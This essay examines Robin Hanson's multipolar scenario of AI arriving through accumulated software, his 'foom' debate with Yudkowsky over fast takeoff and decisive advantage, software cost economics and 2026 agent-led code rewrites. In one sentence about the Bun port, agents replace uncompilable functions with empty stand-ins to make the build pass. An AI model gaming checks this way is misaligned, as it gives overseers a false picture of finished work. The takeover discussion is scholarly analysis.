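# Multipolar AI Scenarios in Which Capability Accumulates as Software

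## The scenario and where it came from

A multipolar AI scenario is a future in which many independent actors, such as companies, governments or private people, control advanced artificial intelligence and none of them dominates. In a unipolar scenario, one actor or tight coalition controls outcomes. AI risk researchers distinguish the two because they tend to go wrong in different ways. Concern about a unipolar future centres on the aims of whoever or whatever ends up in charge. A multipolar future raises older problems of competition, ownership and war, now involving very capable machines.

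In 2015 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had written AI software for a living for nine years, proposed to study one multipolar scenario at length. In this scenario, AI reaches human level roughly as software has always improved, through the accumulation of more and more programs, without a breakthrough in the design of minds. The scenario ends with machines that do nearly every job better than people.

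### What Hanson proposed to assume

Hanson addressed the proposal to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on risks from powerful technologies, and dated it May 17, 2015. The text is part of George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, the university's later application to Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. Hanson made three assumptions:

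- Human-level AI results mainly from the continued accumulation of software tools and packages.
- The costs and values of this software follow patterns like those already seen in software practice.
- No one actor dominates the process of creating or fielding it.

The assumption about costs and values is the least obvious of these, and Hanson's research plan makes it clearer. He wanted to model the cost of writing, testing and extending code, and of adapting it to new surroundings. He also wanted to know how a program's cost and value change with the range of tasks it handles, the number of earlier attempts at the same problem, and the variability of its environment. The assumption is therefore more about economics than engineering. Future AI components could contain ideas no programmer has yet had, and the scenario would still hold if they cost, sold and combined much as present components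 do.

Because of the wording about creating or fielding, the scenario would also fail if one company wrote the only good AI and licensed it to ten thousand others. Use would be widespread, but one actor would dominate creation. Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), the page announcing the grant, defines a multipolar outcome a little differently, as one in which several actors share control of advanced AI and no single group, firm or state holds it. Hanson's own definition is based on influence over outcomes. If a dozen companies each controlled a powerful AI but one government decided what all of them could do with it, the world would arguably be multipolar by the funder's definition and unipolar by Hanson's.

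### Four distinctions

Hanson arrived at the scenario by dividing up the study of future AI in four ways.

Hanson took a path to AI as given and asked about its social consequences, both during the transition to a world dominated by AI and afterward, so the proposal contains no real argument that AI will come by this path. Hanson claimed only that the scenario covers "a non-trivial fraction of interesting cases".

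Hanson chose to study a multipolar future rather than a unipolar one, and noted that economics deals mainly with multipolar social situations. An economist's usual tools, such as models of markets and firms, are less useful when a single actor decides everything.

Hanson listed three candidates for the type of AI that first reaches human-level ability. It might be a brain emulation, or "em", which is a working copy of a particular human brain, made by scanning the brain in fine detail and running a model of its cells on a computer. It might instead come from a relatively steady accumulation of software tools, or from a more dramatic breakthrough in the architecture of minds. The scenario assumes steady accumulation, and much of the later argument about it has been over whether accumulation and breakthrough are as easy to tell apart as Hanson's list makes them seem.

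Hanson also had to choose between predicting and recommending, which economists call positive and normative analysis. He planned a "mostly positive" study of what is likely to happen if the assumptions hold, rather than what anyone should do about it. Disliking the predicted world is therefore not a reason to think the prediction is wrong.

### Why accumulated software should be easier to forecast

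Hanson was finishing *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of competing brain emulations, when he wrote the George Mason University proposal. Oxford University Press published the book in 2016. It dealt mostly with the world after the transition, and Hanson explained in the proposal why it did and why the new project could do better.

An emulation that reproduced most of a brain would not do most of a person's work, and quite possibly would do nothing useful. Developers could therefore spend decades on scanning and modelling with little to sell. Once an emulation worked, they could copy a skilled worker as many times as they had computers to run the copies. Hanson called the resulting transition "especially jerky and disruptive", and therefore especially hard to forecast.

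Software below human level has far more economic value. A program that can only do bookkeeping is still worth buying. Each stage of progress therefore changes prices, sales and the content of jobs, and an economist can follow these changes forward. So Hanson expected to pay more attention this time to the periods before and during the transition.

This seems right, but early sales only produce data about early tasks. A long record of partial automation may be a poor guide to how the transition ends if the last tasks that software takes over differ greatly from the first, or if removing the last human from a process abruptly changes its economics. This limitation doesn't undermine Hanson's comparative claim that this transition should be easier to forecast than one through emulations.

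Hanson planned to spend the first year collecting models of software cost and productivity, borrowing from related industries when none existed for software. In the second year, he would use those models to describe near-human-level AI, paying special attention to the case in which AI software does software engineering. In the third, he would refine and present the results, perhaps in a book. He expected the work to be broad and mostly qualitative, because he had found formal models slow and narrow by comparison when studying emulations.

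### The debate with Yudkowsky

The proposal continued an older argument. In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then wrote for the same blog, began debating how advanced AI would arrive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the exchange in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was the debaters' word for what is now usually called a local or hard takeoff, in which one AI system or project rapidly rises far above all others.

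Yudkowsky thought such a takeoff was likely. An AI good enough at designing AI could improve itself, use the improved version to find the next improvement, and so go from modest to overwhelming ability before anyone else could respond. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), the notes of a discussion held two months before the grant, gives Hanson's reconstruction of the argument. It starts from the view that human intelligence depends on a fairly small number of algorithms or large-scale features of the brain. One new insight into that structure could therefore raise performance a great deal and make the next insight easier to find, and only a few such insights may be missing. If all this is true, a single AI might pull ahead within weeks or days and gain a decisive advantage over every other actor.

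Hanson rejected the first step. He argued that the brain looks like a collection of many modules with different structures, and that a single mental task may draw on several of them. The more parts a system has, the less it gains from an improvement to any one of them. Economies, ecosystems and large programs mostly improve through many small changes, and Hanson expected minds to do the same. He compared AI projects to firms such as Google, whose advances in software gave it a lead that was large within its own industry but small compared with the world economy.

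His second argument was that, for most of history, the inventors of something important gained a significant but not decisive advantage, because others copied the invention or traded with those who had it. Farming and industry both spread this way. A project that needed anything from the rest of the world would have to trade for it, and its advances would tend to leak out as it traded.

Open Philanthropy's staff raised the possibility that a few insights might give an AI a very fast way of learning, which would then produce the many complicated parts. This would avoid the argument from modules, because Hanson could be right that a capable mind is complex but wrong that people must build the complexity piece by piece. His argument about copying and trade would still hold, since a learning method can also spread to competitors if they have the time and means to use it.

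According to the conversation notes, Hanson did not find a massive rise in growth rates implausible in principle, even in the near future, but he thought it very unlikely that the emergence of one superintelligent AI would cause it. The two men disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across a world economy whose members trade with and imitate one another. Growth inside one project leads towards a unipolar future, while worldwide growth leaves room for a multipolar one, so Hanson's later scenario depends on his side of this debate being at least roughly correct.

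The answer also affects when to prepare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview by a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson granted that early work makes sense if AI appears suddenly in one place, because the only chance to influence it would come beforehand and nobody can predict when. But he thought people overestimated the probability of that case. Some years later, Hanania reported in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson put the chance of a fast takeoff ending the world at less than 1%. Much of the disagreement is about lumpiness, or how much of the value of progress comes from a few large advances.

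Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, covered both outcomes in *Superintelligence* (2014). Most of the book concerns a project that gains a decisive strategic advantage and may then form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A separate chapter covers multipolar outcomes, in which many AI systems compete in an economy where machine labour is cheap and easy to copy. Bostrom did not consider these outcomes safe, and he thought they might not last, because a singleton could still form after the transition. He also argued that a faster takeoff makes the leading project more likely to end up without rivals, because other projects have less time to catch up.

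### Gradual, multipolar and slow

Bostrom's point about speed helps explain why people often conflate two of Hanson's assumptions, gradual progress and a multipolar outcome. Gradual progress makes a multipolar outcome more likely because rivals have more chances to keep up when AI improves in small steps, but neither guarantees the other.

Hanson's emulation scenario is multipolar, with many firms and emulations competing and no one in control. The transition is still sudden, because partial emulations are worth so little.

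The rise of the human species is a fair example of gradual progress without a multipolar outcome, although humans have remained thoroughly multipolar among themselves. In the 2016 Open Philanthropy conversation, Hanson cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that humans came to dominate mainly through culture, the store of knowledge and habits that each generation passes to the next. That store grew by accumulation, but other species could neither copy it nor trade for it, and humans now decide the fate of most of them. Something similar could happen with AI if a state allowed only one developer, kept its code secret, and added to it a little every month until nobody outside could compete.

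Progress can be gradual without being slow, because a long series of small steps could still be over in a few years. Hanson expected it to be both. *AI As Software Grant*, his blog post announcing the project, describes a software sector that "slowly grows to take over the economy", and in the AI Impacts interview he put human-level AI at least a century away. The scenario itself doesn't specify a date. If human-level AI arrived early, that would count against Hanson's timeline but not against his three assumptions, as long as the steps stayed small and many actors took them.

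### The grant, and what came of it

Open Philanthropy recommended the grant of $264,525 over three years in June 2016, and raised it to $277,435 the following year to cover higher costs of releasing Hanson from teaching. It hoped the work would produce useful data and an example for others to follow in analysing different scenarios. It did not think this class of scenarios was necessarily the most likely. Its main reservation was that the scenario might turn out to be very unlikely, and foreseeably so, for instance because advanced AI systems prove very different from other kinds of software.

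In response to this worry, Hanson took no fundamental change in software as his baseline and asked anyone who expected AI software to differ from that of the previous seventy years to say how, in terms familiar to software engineers or economists. Several readers of his post responded. One pointed out that AI increasingly consisted of neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on huge datasets rather than from a programmer's explicit instructions. The reader added that such systems are hard to test and would become harder and harder to reason about. Another suggested that accuracy might grow only with the logarithm of the amount of training data, while the cost of the data grew in proportion to the amount. Each equal gain in accuracy would then cost several times as much as the last, and needing fresh data for each task would change which uses of AI are profitable.

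Later developments have supported the first of these replies. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large trained networks, and nobody assembled their abilities tool by tool. That counts against a literal reading of "accumulation of software tools". It counts less against the economic reading, where the questions are how large the advances are, how easily others can copy them, and whether the results still have to fit in with a large amount of older software and human work.

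The book does not seem to have appeared. Hanson's publication list, *Robin D. Hanson*, has entries up to July 2022 but includes no book on AI as software. A later biography, also titled *Robin D. Hanson*, names only *The Age of Em* and *The Elephant in the Brain*, a 2018 book on hidden motives. By April 2022, according to EA Forum's *Robin Hanson*, the next book he was working on was about aliens. There is also no record of a single long report in place of the planned book. Hanson published blog essays that carry out parts of the plan. *A Tangled Task Future*, for example, describes human jobs in terms that software engineers use for code.

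The closest academic publication is Scholl and Hanson's *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2019), which used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. It found no sign of a revolution in the amount of automation or in the kinds of job affected. The paper's subject and date fit the project, although the abstract names no funder. The result is consistent with gradual change, but Hanson acknowledged in *Automation* that the experts' standards may have drifted over the twenty years and hidden a real increase. In May 2025, he added a note to his post *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that five more years of data do not change the results much.

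## How software accumulates and takes over tasks

Hanson's scenario requires the stock of software to grow until it can do almost every job. People have been adding to that stock since the first computers, so engineers and economists know a fair amount about what additions cost and why some tasks remain unautomated. They know less about how far this experience still applies now that AI agents (AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) write much of the code.

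### How the stock grows

A programmer writes a program for a particular purpose. If parts of it are useful elsewhere, other programmers copy them, or someone gathers them into a library, a set of ready-made functions that any program can call. Once many programs rely on the same library, the way they call it becomes an interface standard, and people design new software to fit it. A new company then writes only the part specific to its business and uses existing software for the rest.

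Hanson's *Why Does Software Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, quotes the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who says that programmers in the 1970s wrote everything from scratch. If every start-up still had to build its own database engine and web server, Lemire argues, doing anything would cost millions of dollars. One of his examples is Linux, which Linus Torvalds first wrote to run Unix on 386 PCs. It now runs much of the internet and forms the basis of Android.

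Programmers also have to adapt programs to new hardware, laws and customers, and they usually try this before they consider writing new ones. Each change tends to add connections between a program's parts, which makes the next useful change harder. This growing difficulty is called software rot. *Producing Systems That Do Not Rot* (2012) quotes an early description by the software engineer Fred Brooks, who wrote that repairs "tend to destroy the structure" and that fixing eventually stops gaining ground. At some point the owner replaces the system, so part of what the world spends on software doesn't add to the existing stock.

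### What size does to cost

The standard way to estimate the cost of an addition is the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 projects at the aerospace company TRW. Its core is a single equation:

effort = a × size^b

Effort is measured in person-months and size in thousands of lines of code. Boehm fitted a and b to past projects and found that b ranged from 1.05, for small teams working on familiar problems, to 1.20, for software that must work within tight hardware and operating constraints. The University of Southern California's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* describes a revision he later led.

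If the exponent b were 1, a program twice as long would take twice the effort. At 1.20, it takes 2.3 times the effort, and a program ten times as long takes nearly 16 times the effort, so each line takes about 58% more effort. The usual explanation is that large projects need more coordination, because many people work at once on parts that are closely connected, incompletely defined and still changing.

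When the exponent b is above 1, dividing a program into independent pieces reduces the effort needed to write it. With b at 1.20, ten equal pieces would take 37% less effort than one program of the same combined length, though the saving shrinks to the extent that the pieces still have to fit together. An exponent above 1 also weakens the effect of cheaper programming. If AI made every unit of effort ten times cheaper and left b unchanged, the same budget would buy a program only about 6.8 times as large.

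These exponents are uncertain. Comstock, Jiang and Davies, in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, report no consensus on whether larger projects are generally more or less productive. Whether the same data show economies or diseconomies of scale can depend on whether analysts predict effort from size or size from effort. Larger projects may also appear less productive partly because they have larger teams, and that part of the effect could shrink if a few engineers with agents can replace a department.

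Reusing software also takes work. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, the paper that introduced the revised COCOMO, treats the cost of reusing and re-engineering code as a nonlinear function of the amount changed. For example, a programmer changing ten lines of someone else's component may first have to understand the other thousand.

### Tangled tasks

In *A Tangled Task Future*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to all the jobs in the economy. He compares automation to untangling a pile of cables, where it makes sense to start with the least tangled cable in the least tangled part of the pile. A task is tangled if it must be coordinated in detail with many other tasks. An intricate task isn't necessarily tangled, since it may have only a few simple connections to other tasks.

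Firms already organise work around tangling by putting closely connected tasks into one job and closely connected jobs into one team. They do this because coordination is easiest within one person's head and gets harder across divisions and between firms. Hanson lists judging quality, determining compliance, planning, selling and resolving conflicts among the more tangled tasks, and monitoring, estimating, operating machines and repairing equipment among the less tangled ones.

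Before computers, people had to do every mental task, even those that use a tiny fraction of human ability, such as adding up columns of figures. Software took over these simple tasks first. As hardware got cheaper and firms could spend more on software, they automated tasks that use more of the brain's tools and have more connections to other tasks. Highly connected tasks are harder to automate because changing one requires changes to the tasks connected to it, which adds to the cost.

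Hanson mentions the relevant costs without writing down a formula, but a simple rule follows from them. Over one year, a task is worth automating when

yearly uses × saving per use > cost of writing the software + cost of adapting neighbouring tasks

Suppose an office performs a task 1,000 times a year, and software would save $4.90 each time, perhaps by replacing $5.00 of labour with $0.10 of computing. The software would save $4,900 a year. Writing it would cost $20,000, and changing the forms, procedures and other programs around it would cost another $10,000.

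| Case | Writing | Adapting neighbours | Total cost | Uses needed to pay back in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 | 6,123 |
| Writing ten times cheaper | $2,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | 2,449 |
| Writing free | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2,041 |
| Both ten times cheaper | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | 613 |

At 1,000 uses, only the last case passes. Writing the software starts out as two-thirds of the cost, but once writing costs a tenth as much, adapting makes up five-sixths of the total. Even if the software were free to write, the cost of adapting would keep it from paying for itself within the year. For a firm willing to wait, the tenfold drop in writing costs would cut the payback time from about six years to two and a half, provided that upkeep costs nothing and the surroundings stay as they are.

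Porting an old blog program shows what adapting software can involve. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) recalls moving DasBlog, roughly 40,000 lines of code, to a newer Microsoft framework. Existing settings, themes and news feeds had to keep working, old web addresses still had to lead somewhere, and users' old passwords had to remain valid. None of this was the program's main purpose, but people and other programs had come to depend on it.

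A weakness of Hanson's account is that nobody has a good independent measure of tangling. If people call a task tangled only after software has failed at it, the theory predicts nothing. But Hanson does make some predictions in his two lists, and the evidence from programming in 2026 only partly fits them.

### The rewrites of 2026

Software companies long treated rewriting a large program from scratch as a mistake. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called Netscape's decision to do so the worst strategic error a software company could make (Engineer's Codex, 2026, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*). But in 2026 several companies rewrote large programs, with AI agents writing most of the new code.

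Bun is a widely used program for running and building JavaScript software. It was written in the programming language Zig, with 535,496 lines of code excluding comments, and had recurring crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used an AI model to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors before the program runs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025.

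Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then had it write up the result as a guide. He tried the method on three files and then ran it on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the new version, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning. The first full version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which Sumner divided among 64 agents. The agents then worked through the failing tests.

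The new version passed every test, and Sumner merged it after 11 days. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the job, and that Bun would never have spent that year. The port is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, all since fixed. Version 1.4 also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

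GitHub's rewrite was slower and more cautious. The company moved the Copilot runtime, which manages sessions, tools and model calls for its coding agents, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to Engineer's Codex, this took about three and a half months, roughly $120,000 of AI use and around three weeks of one engineer's time. That engineer, Stephen Toub, estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) wrote that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents.

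The headline that one engineer did the migration alone is a little misleading. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, notes that colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the work, and that no human read all 800,000 lines. The team replaced one component at a time through 128 pull requests (proposed changes that someone checks before they join the main code), by InfoQ's count in *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). Users kept receiving new releases throughout.

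Both projects cost 15 to 21 cents of AI use per line of finished code, excluding salaries. But they had an unusual advantage, because the old program served as an exact description of what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite of over a million checks, which worked on both versions because it was written in a different language from Bun itself. Engineer's Codex argues that new products are harder because no existing program defines how they should behave.

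In Hanson's terms, these programs were enormously complicated inside, but the tests already specified most of what neighbouring systems relied on. Adapting those systems therefore cost almost nothing, and a large fall in the cost of writing was enough to make the work worthwhile. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed when Anthropic's own coding tool switched to the new Bun.

This supports Hanson's emphasis on connections over internal difficulty, but it is evidence against treating whole kinds of task as permanently tangled. Hanson lists judging quality among the more tangled tasks, yet agents did a great deal of it in the Bun project. They were able to because they were comparing new code with old code and test results. Deciding whether customers find a product good is also a judgement of quality, but its connections are much harder to cut.

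Agents have built large programs from scratch as well. OpenAI reports that three engineers directing its Codex agents produced a codebase of about a million lines in five months, starting with no human-written code. At Microsoft, a small team took Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work, from an empty codebase to worldwide release in about four and a half months. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on a single day in October. The engineers concentrated on writing specifications, setting security boundaries and reviewing the riskier changes. A line count is a poor measure of how useful a program is, but these two cases show that agents can do more than translate existing code.

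Coordination also remains a problem. Surfing Complexity's *The coming coordination calamity* argues that the burden of coordination grows with the number of agents, much as it does with the number of people, and that it will fall on the engineers who manage them. Sumner had a small version of this problem about two minutes after starting on the full set of files, when agents sharing one copy of the code began to hide and discard each other's unfinished work. He had to forbid the commands responsible and split the agents into groups. So AI has clearly cut the price of effort in the COCOMO equation, but its effect on the exponent is unknown.

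### Whether cheap rewriting removes rot

Lemire offered Linux and Apache, an old and heavily patched web server, as evidence against software rot, since both became more flexible with age. In reply, Hanson distinguished a system's content from its architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else. He thinks systems like Linux lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem, so people could keep adding content. When a new environment requires a different architecture, the owners of a large system usually can't adapt it and have to start again.

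Hanson still held this view in an August 2025 interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, where he argued that refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) only delays the end. In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, he acknowledged that designers report having completely halted ageing in some systems, mostly those that were small and simple, were in stable environments, or received "crazy amounts of redesign effort".

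AI agents might make that last exception ordinary practice. If a redesign requires a hundred thousand dollars instead of several years of skilled work, a firm can afford one whenever its code gets too awkward. Speed also helps. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month rewrite used to stretch beyond two years because colleagues kept adding features to the old version. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly wrote that starting from scratch rarely works, partly because the old system keeps changing. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this problem, and GitHub avoided it by replacing parts of the running system.

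The Bun project is weaker evidence on rot than it first appears, though, because Sumner chose to keep the old architecture. He wanted the Rust code to look like a direct translation so that his team could still maintain it, which meant keeping any poor design decisions in the original. Some of those might date from his early years with Zig. Zig's creator, Kelley (2026), was scathing about that period in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, writing that Sumner jumped into problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, with mediocre engineering results.

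Bun's Zig code compiled as a single unit, and Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 separately compiled parts. Many of these had circular dependencies, so agents worked out where the code causing them should go and moved it. Systems whose structure has deteriorated need this kind of repair. The example shows that agents can change an architecture to some extent, but not that they can invent a better one for a different purpose.

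Another obstacle to rewriting old code is that it contains years of small fixes for problems nobody wrote down. One reader of Overcoming Bias objected to rewriting because much of what looks like clutter is really bug fixes. The Bun regressions show how easily a rewrite can lose necessary behaviour. In one case, a necessary line sat inside a type of check that Rust leaves out of release versions. The code looked almost the same in both languages and worked in testing builds, but failed for users.

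Rewriting a system also leaves the systems it connects to unchanged. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software engineering professor Arie van Deursen called it dangerously naive to expect a few engineers with AI to modernise multi-million-line systems in months. He was criticising a Microsoft job advertisement with the slogan of one engineer, one month and one million lines. The Bun and GitHub projects came fairly close to that rate, so his criticism no longer holds up well as a claim about writing code. But van Deursen was worried mainly about government and finance. A bank's payment system may have no complete set of tests, and it may exchange data with hundreds of other systems whose owners don't want to change anything. In the worked example above, dealing with these problems is the $10,000 cost that stays the same when writing code gets cheaper.

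Little is known yet about how well AI-written code ages. Bun's team finds the Rust version about as easy to work with as the Zig version, but the team is judging its own work, only a couple of months after the merge. GitHub finished its rewrite in September 2026. Microsoft began a longer trial in May 2025 to learn whether a coding agent could contribute usefully to the millions of lines of code behind its .NET programming platform. Maintenance problems take years to show, and the useful test will be whether people and agents can still change these programs easily after several rounds of new requirements.

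Software rot seems most likely to become a regular maintenance cost instead of a reason to abandon programs, at least for those with good tests and a single owner. Where many organisations share an interface, the old arrangement can survive however cheap it is to write new code.

### Human minds as legacy software

Hanson concludes from tangling and rot that descendants of human minds might keep working indefinitely. He concedes that people eventually lose to machines if their minds stay inside their brains, because artificial hardware keeps improving and brains don't. But if brain emulation or a similar technology moved human mental software onto computers, it could run on the same hardware as artificial software, and only the quality of the software would matter.

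Hanson sees two advantages for minds like ours over other software on equal hardware. First, language, law, firms and tools have all adapted to human minds, which makes those minds a legacy system, something old that stays in use because too much else depends on it. Second, the brain integrates a very wide range of tools far better than any large program does, and Hanson expects programs written by other programs to be even less well integrated than those written by people.

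People who expect human-like software to lose to other kinds of software usually argue that it is biased, forgetful, hard to modify and slow to communicate. Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* compares these reasons with the results of two informal Twitter polls from August 2017. Only about a quarter of respondents expected human-like software to lose badly to familiar kinds of software. Most expected entirely new kinds to appear and beat both. Hanson replied that a new kind starts at a disadvantage, because nobody has yet invested in it or adapted other systems to it. *Entrenchit Happens*, on Overcoming Bias, adds that the world rarely replaces a whole set of interlocking practices, such as its legal systems or the basic design of its computers, even when people know of many alternatives.

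Language models have considerably weakened the argument about legacy systems, though it does show that human-like software isn't certain to lose. The models read documents written for people, take instructions in ordinary language and use tools designed for human programmers. Sumner's agents worked from a written guide and reviewed each other's code, much as a human team would. Hanson predicted that future workers might use descendants of human language and human organisation, and this looks right so far. He expected those workers to be descended from human brains, but software without that ancestry can also use human language and organisation.

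Timing also weakens his argument, because emulations don't exist yet and firms are already rearranging work around AI agents. By the time anyone can emulate a human mind, much of the surrounding world may have adapted to AI, which would then have the advantage of being the installed system.

Hanson's view of integration is harder to judge. Agents in the Bun project sometimes behaved as he would expect. For example, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins so that the whole program would compile. A new instruction to the reviewing agents stopped this within hours. Hanson also assumed that engineers would have to join separate mental tools by hand, but training produces one network with many abilities already combined. Whether one such system or many cooperating ones will do most of the work is a separate dispute.

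A reader of the Twitter-poll post objected that employers would strip emulations of whatever a job didn't need, such as a help-line worker's ability to take offence. After enough of this, the winner of the competition might not be very human. Another reader answered that firms would still value speech and general thinking. The disagreement is partly about what "human" means, but it matters to anyone who finds Hanson's conclusion comforting.

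### How far trained models behave like ordinary software

A trained model only partly fits Hanson's assumption about costs. Like ordinary software, it is expensive to create and cheap to copy. But ordinary software came from an enormous number of separate projects, most of them small enough for one firm to finance. The developer of a leading model has to commit a very large sum to training before it has anything to sell.

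A developer can use the same model to translate code, answer customers and summarise contracts, which spreads the cost of training over all these tasks. The automation rule's cost of writing software may then fall to the cost of writing some good instructions. A model that can handle the same emails and forms as the person it replaces may also reduce the cost of adapting neighbouring tasks. If both costs fall together, automation could move much faster than the history of conventional software suggests.

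Running a model still costs money, however, while running an accounting program is nearly free. The $165,000 for Bun paid for one rewrite, and a second would have needed its own budget. Developers also can't repair a model by editing a few lines, so they train it further or replace it, and the users then have to adjust. Brekelmans reports that the agents at Copilot Cowork improved every few weeks, and each time some part of the team's working process stopped making sense.

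The software around the models, which developers call a harness, is much more conventional. It gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and limits what it may do. Copilot's runtime is one example, and Jovanović lists several Microsoft and GitHub products that depend on it. Improvements to it are small, but they add up. GitHub's *How we make AI coding more cost efficient without sacrificing task quality* reports that four separate changes each reduced AI credit use by 2.3% to 5.5%, and that the other products built on the same harness also benefited.

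The harness and the model are also partly separable. GitHub tested its harness with models from different companies on a set of command-line tasks and found that it did about as well as those companies' own harnesses, or better. A firm can therefore change models and keep most of the surrounding software.

So the "typical software" assumption describes the harness well but the model badly. How much this weakens Hanson's scenario depends on which supplies most of the new capability. If the harness does, capability should grow through thousands of modest additions by many firms. If the model does, a few training runs determine how fast everyone else's software improves, as seems to have happened with Copilot Cowork.

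## Whether AI advances in many small steps or a few large ones

Lumpiness is the degree to which the value of progress comes from a few large advances. When lumpiness is low, each discovery is a small part of what there is to find, so a team that makes one gains only a modest lead while its rivals make others. When it is high, a team that alone finds the next large advance can move far ahead of everyone else. In 2018 Hanson wrote that unusual lumpiness was the main reason he knew of to expect one AI system to pull far ahead. Such a lead also depends on how fast discoveries spread, because the team has to keep the advance to itself for a while.

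### Hanson's argument and AlphaGo Zero

Research on innovation has mostly found that the value comes from many small improvements and a few big ones. Hanson expects the same of AI by default. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that a chart of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800 is a bit bumpy, but that the biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small matching ones before they work, which spreads their effect over time. He accepts some exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

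Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, was evidence that AI would be another exception. The program learned the game entirely by playing against itself and soon beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. Yudkowsky emphasised that discarding everything people knew about Go had made it play better. He also pointed out that it had improved quickly without redesigning itself.

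Hanson replied that one large AI advance shouldn't much change estimates of how the sizes of AI advances are distributed, just as one unusually large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. In the 2019 interview he agreed that the original AlphaGo was a lump, but said it was in line with the lumpiness of the previous 70 years of computing.

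The comparison with earthquakes is a little too convenient, because seismologists have long records and already know the distribution of earthquake sizes fairly well. People who are unsure how large AI advances tend to be should treat one large advance as at least some evidence that AI progress is lumpy. But Go is a single game with fixed rules that a program can practise millions of times, so a large advance in Go could be a much smaller one across all the jobs in Hanson's scenario.

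### The citation test

On Sam Harris's podcast, Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson proposed a test that people could run immediately. Researchers tend to cite important papers more often, so if progress in machine learning is unusually concentrated in a few large advances, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Hanson expected citations to recent machine learning papers to be about as unequal as those in other fields.

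He based this on a *Science* article reporting that citations follow nearly the same curve in most fields, once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano had found this pattern in 14 fields in *Universality of citation distributions* (2008). The curve is roughly lognormal, so the logarithms of the citation counts form a bell curve. Its width, σ, measures how unequal the citations are. Radicchi and colleagues fitted σ² = 1.3 (σ of about 1.14) to all the fields together, and values from 1.0 to 1.8 to separate fields.

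Suppose the value of advances has the same kind of distribution. Weighting each advance by its value moves the bell curve up by σ² and leaves its width unchanged. The top 1% of advances start 2.33σ above the original centre, which is (2.33 − σ) widths above the new one. Their share of the total value is therefore

share of the top 1% = Φ(σ − 2.33)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The same reasoning gives the other columns in this table.

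| σ | Top 1% of advances | Top 10% | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9% | 39% | 16% |
| 1.14 (citations) | 12% | 44% | 13% |
| 2.0 | 37% | 76% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 75% | 96% | 0.1% |

If the value of advances is spread as widely as citations are, the top 1% are worth about as much as the entire bottom half. That is very unequal, but a single advance may still not be decisive. The largest of 10,000 advances would typically account for about 0.4% of their total value at σ = 1.14, and only 2% or 3% at σ = 2. Similarly, the most cited of the 8,440 mathematics papers that Radicchi and colleagues counted for 1999 had 191 citations, a little under 0.4% of the field's total.

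The number of advances still to come matters at least as much as the spread in their value. If only ten remained, the largest would typically account for about a third of the total value, even at σ = 1.14. Yudkowsky argued that few important insights may be missing, so he could accept Hanson's spread and still expect one discovery to put whoever made it far ahead.

Citation patterns are also less uniform than Hanson assumed. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, checked 184 fields and concluded that the claim of universality was not warranted. If citation distributions were universal, about 10% of the papers in every field would be among the top 10% overall, after adjusting for each field's average. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55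 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. The fit improved considerably when Waltman and colleagues excluded uncited papers, as the 2008 study did.

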